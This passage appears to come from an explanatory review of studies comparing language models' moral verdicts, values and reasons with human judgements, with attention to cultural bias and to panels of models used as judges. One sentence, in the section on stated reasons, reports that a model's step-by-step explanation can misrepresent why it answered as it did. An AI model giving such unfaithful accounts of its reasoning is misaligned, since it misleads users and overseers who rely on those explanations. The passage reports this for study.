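Models also give similar answers when they aren't asked for a verdict. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists. The average similarity between pairs of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 is the highest possible. Two models from the same developer wrote an identical motto for a social media page. Jiang and colleagues warn that a group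 of models may therefore add less variety than it appears to.

These similarity scores are hard to interpret because answers to the same request share a topic and a format. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and 20% to 32% of those pairs still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored that high two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own test, 80.5% of the answers about time compared it to a river. People may also think of a river first, but neither study collected answers from them.

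Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each answer in a set, and found that models used as judges matched the human ratings less well when the raters' preferences differed. A panel of such judges would be least reliable on the questions where recording people's differences matters most.

### Sampling value profiles

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* also presents a way to make a model's verdicts more varied, called Dynamic Moral Profiling:

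1. A classifier identifies the values in people's comments, such as honesty or autonomy, and the researchers group them into 60 kinds.
2. The researchers estimate how often people cite each value when they discuss a given topic.
3. For each human judgement on a dilemma, a program draws a profile at random, consisting of a few values with weights. Values that people often cite on that topic come up more often.
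4. The model judges the dilemma once under each profile, and the researchers count the verdicts.

The second step starts from G₀, the frequency of each value across all comments. The distribution for a topic t is

Gₜ ~ Dirichlet(10 × G₀)

A Dirichlet distribution generates sets of proportions that add up to 1. The proportions vary around G₀, and the number 10 controls how far a topic can differ from the overall pattern. A higher number would keep the topics more alike.

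The method reduced the average gap from 0.22 to 0.08, and from 0.31 to 0.05 on the most divisive dilemmas. The detailed values seem to matter, because profiles drawn in the same way from six broad moral categories brought no improvement, and neither did telling the model to answer as a person of a certain age and gender. If any random instructions could narrow the gap, simply by making verdicts vary and so moving a 100–0 result towards the middle, these alternatives should have narrowed it too.

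The gap of 0.05 is surprisingly small. If a model knew the exact human split and gave 32 independent verdicts in those proportions, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.07. Divisive posts may have attracted more comments than average, which would lower the 0.07 figure. The researchers also counted values across all the comments in the dataset, including those on the dilemmas they tested, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a new community.

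The method depends on human data. It shows that a model can reproduce much of a community's disagreement once someone has told it what that community cares about, but not that models would do so without this help. A hospital that already had thousands of comments from its patients could also learn what they care about by reading the comments.

### Reasons

In the same dataset, the ten values that models cited most made up 81.6% of their citations, while people's top ten made up only 35.2%. Nine of the ten values were the same on both lists, but models relied on them more heavily. Autonomy, for example, accounted for 22.3% of the values that models cited and 5.5% of those that people cited. Some of this difference is to be expected when ten models are compared with a large crowd of commenters who each write in their own way.

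Machidon and colleagues made a closer comparison by having annotators and models choose reasons from the same lists. The first two rows of the table give the overlap, which is the number of principles both chose divided by the number at least one chose. If one picks harm and honesty and the other picks harm and respect, the overlap is one third. The last two rows give the share of cases in which both chose the same reason.

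| | Between annotators | Between frontier models | Between annotators and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles that make an action wrong | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Principles that bear on an excuse | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Main reason for judging an excuse | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Reason for judging an expectation | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

People often gave different reasons from one another, and models' reasons differed from people's only somewhat more. The last column includes four smaller open-weight models, which may have lowered its figures. The clearest result is that the frontier models' reasons overlapped with each other much more than people's reasons did, especially on the principles.

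In one case, a driver refuses to pay a toll "because I stole this car". Every annotator and every model rejected the excuse. Two of the three annotators called it irrelevant, since a thief owes the toll like anyone else, while all the models called it morally wrong. Across all the excuses, annotators most often chose "irrelevant" (38%), while the frontier models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time. Models also cited promise-keeping much less often than people did. A model that objects to theft but overlooks the duty to pay might misjudge a driver whose excuse is weak but innocent.

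In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that such tests underestimate models. They used dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points that a good analysis should cover. Three leading models covered 68% to 72% of those points when they wrote ordinary answers, and 84% to 89% when they had to write a list like the philosophers'. On a set of 100 cases, the models' lists contained more than twice as many unique points as the philosophers'.

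This is good evidence that models can identify the considerations that people find relevant. But the test hardly separates strong models from weak ones. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81% of the points and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 89%, so a long list of general considerations may be enough to score well. The result is also compatible with that of Machidon and colleagues, because a model can identify promises as relevant and still give them less weight than people do when it has to choose.

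*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) measured such weights more directly. Kirgis asked 21 models to rate the wrongness of 116 acts from 0 to 4 and compared their ratings with those of a representative sample of Americans. On average, models judged cruelty, unfairness and restrictions on liberty more harshly than people did. They were more lenient about disloyalty, disobedience and acts that people find degrading. The largest difference was over disloyal acts, such as an employee joking with competitors about his company's bad year. Kirgis suggests that loyalty may often conflict with honesty, which developers train models to value.

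The models' pattern of moral verdicts is closer to that of American liberals than American conservatives. OpenAI's models were especially lenient about disloyalty, while those from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI were closer to the average American, so the choice of models would affect a panel's verdict. But most models leaned the same way. Differing from the national average is not a moral mistake, since plenty of Americans differ from it just as much.

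All these comparisons use stated reasons, which may not be what produced the verdict. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a model's step-by-step explanation can systematically misrepresent the reasons for its answer. People also justify their intuitions after the fact, so the studies may only compare two styles of justification. Models and humans can also behave similarly for different reasons. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), six models became more willing to accept harm to one person for the good of others after discussing a dilemma in groups. Human groups shift the same way, but apparently through a different mechanism.

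### Rankings that appear only on average

Averaging answers can make models appear to share a firm set of values even when their separate answers don't support this. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models to compare violations of seven moral principles in pairs and say which was worse. Each model answered 12 sets of questions, covering six levels of severity with the options in both orders. The researchers then checked whether the answers in each set fitted a single ranking of the principles.

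By a lenient standard, 36 of the 60 sets of choices produced a ranking. Only eight did when the model had to make each choice with a probability of at least 90%. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or whether there was one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Yet when the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models had almost the same ranking. Physical harm came first and disloyalty last, much as most people in an earlier study had ranked them. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking did not match the ranking from any of the model's individual sets.

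Suppose a model tends to pick whichever violation comes first. It picks physical harm over disloyalty with probability 0.9 when harm comes first and 0.3 when it comes second. The average is 0.6, so harm seems to rank higher, even though the model usually picks disloyalty when disloyalty comes first. Wasson and colleagues call the averaged ranking an artefact, which may be too strong. Averaging over both orders is a standard way to remove a bias towards the first option, and the 0.6 could reflect a weak but real tendency. But a user who asks once will often get an answer that contradicts the ranking. The researchers inferred each choice from the probabilities of the model's first word, before any reasoning, so models that reason first may be more consistent.

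### Other languages and cultures

The people in these studies include users of an English-language forum, five annotators with a broadly Central European background, and raters mostly from the United States and England. They don't represent humanity as a whole, so a model's agreement with them is weak evidence that it agrees with people elsewhere.

*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 open-weight models with judgements people had given in their own languages. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Their reasoning varied less between languages. In the model the researchers examined most closely, reasoning about consequences was the most common kind in every language except Hindi.

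Low scores seem to be partly due to the models' weaker command of some languages, so they don't necessarily mean that the models apply English-speaking values. On a test where Chinese annotators had supplied the answers, the models did slightly better when the questions were in English than in Chinese.

Surveys give more direct evidence about values. According to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), an earlier study of five GPT models found that their answers most resembled those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming a country in the prompt brought later versions' answers closer to those of its people for 71% to 81% of countries, but did not fully remove the bias. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025), models treated most topics as more widely accepted, and less disputed between countries, than surveys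 show, and multilingual models did no better. If every model on a panel has the same cultural bias, their unanimous verdict could be a minority view in the user's country.

Developers have since replaced most of the models in these studies, and it is hard to predict how newer ones would compare. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that larger models matched a clear human consensus much better than small ones. But when people disagreed, every model they tested gave far less varied answers than people did. Kirgis found that each developer's more capable models were further from the average American. More capable models may therefore improve a panel's verdicts where people agree, without making the panel a better guide to how people disagree.
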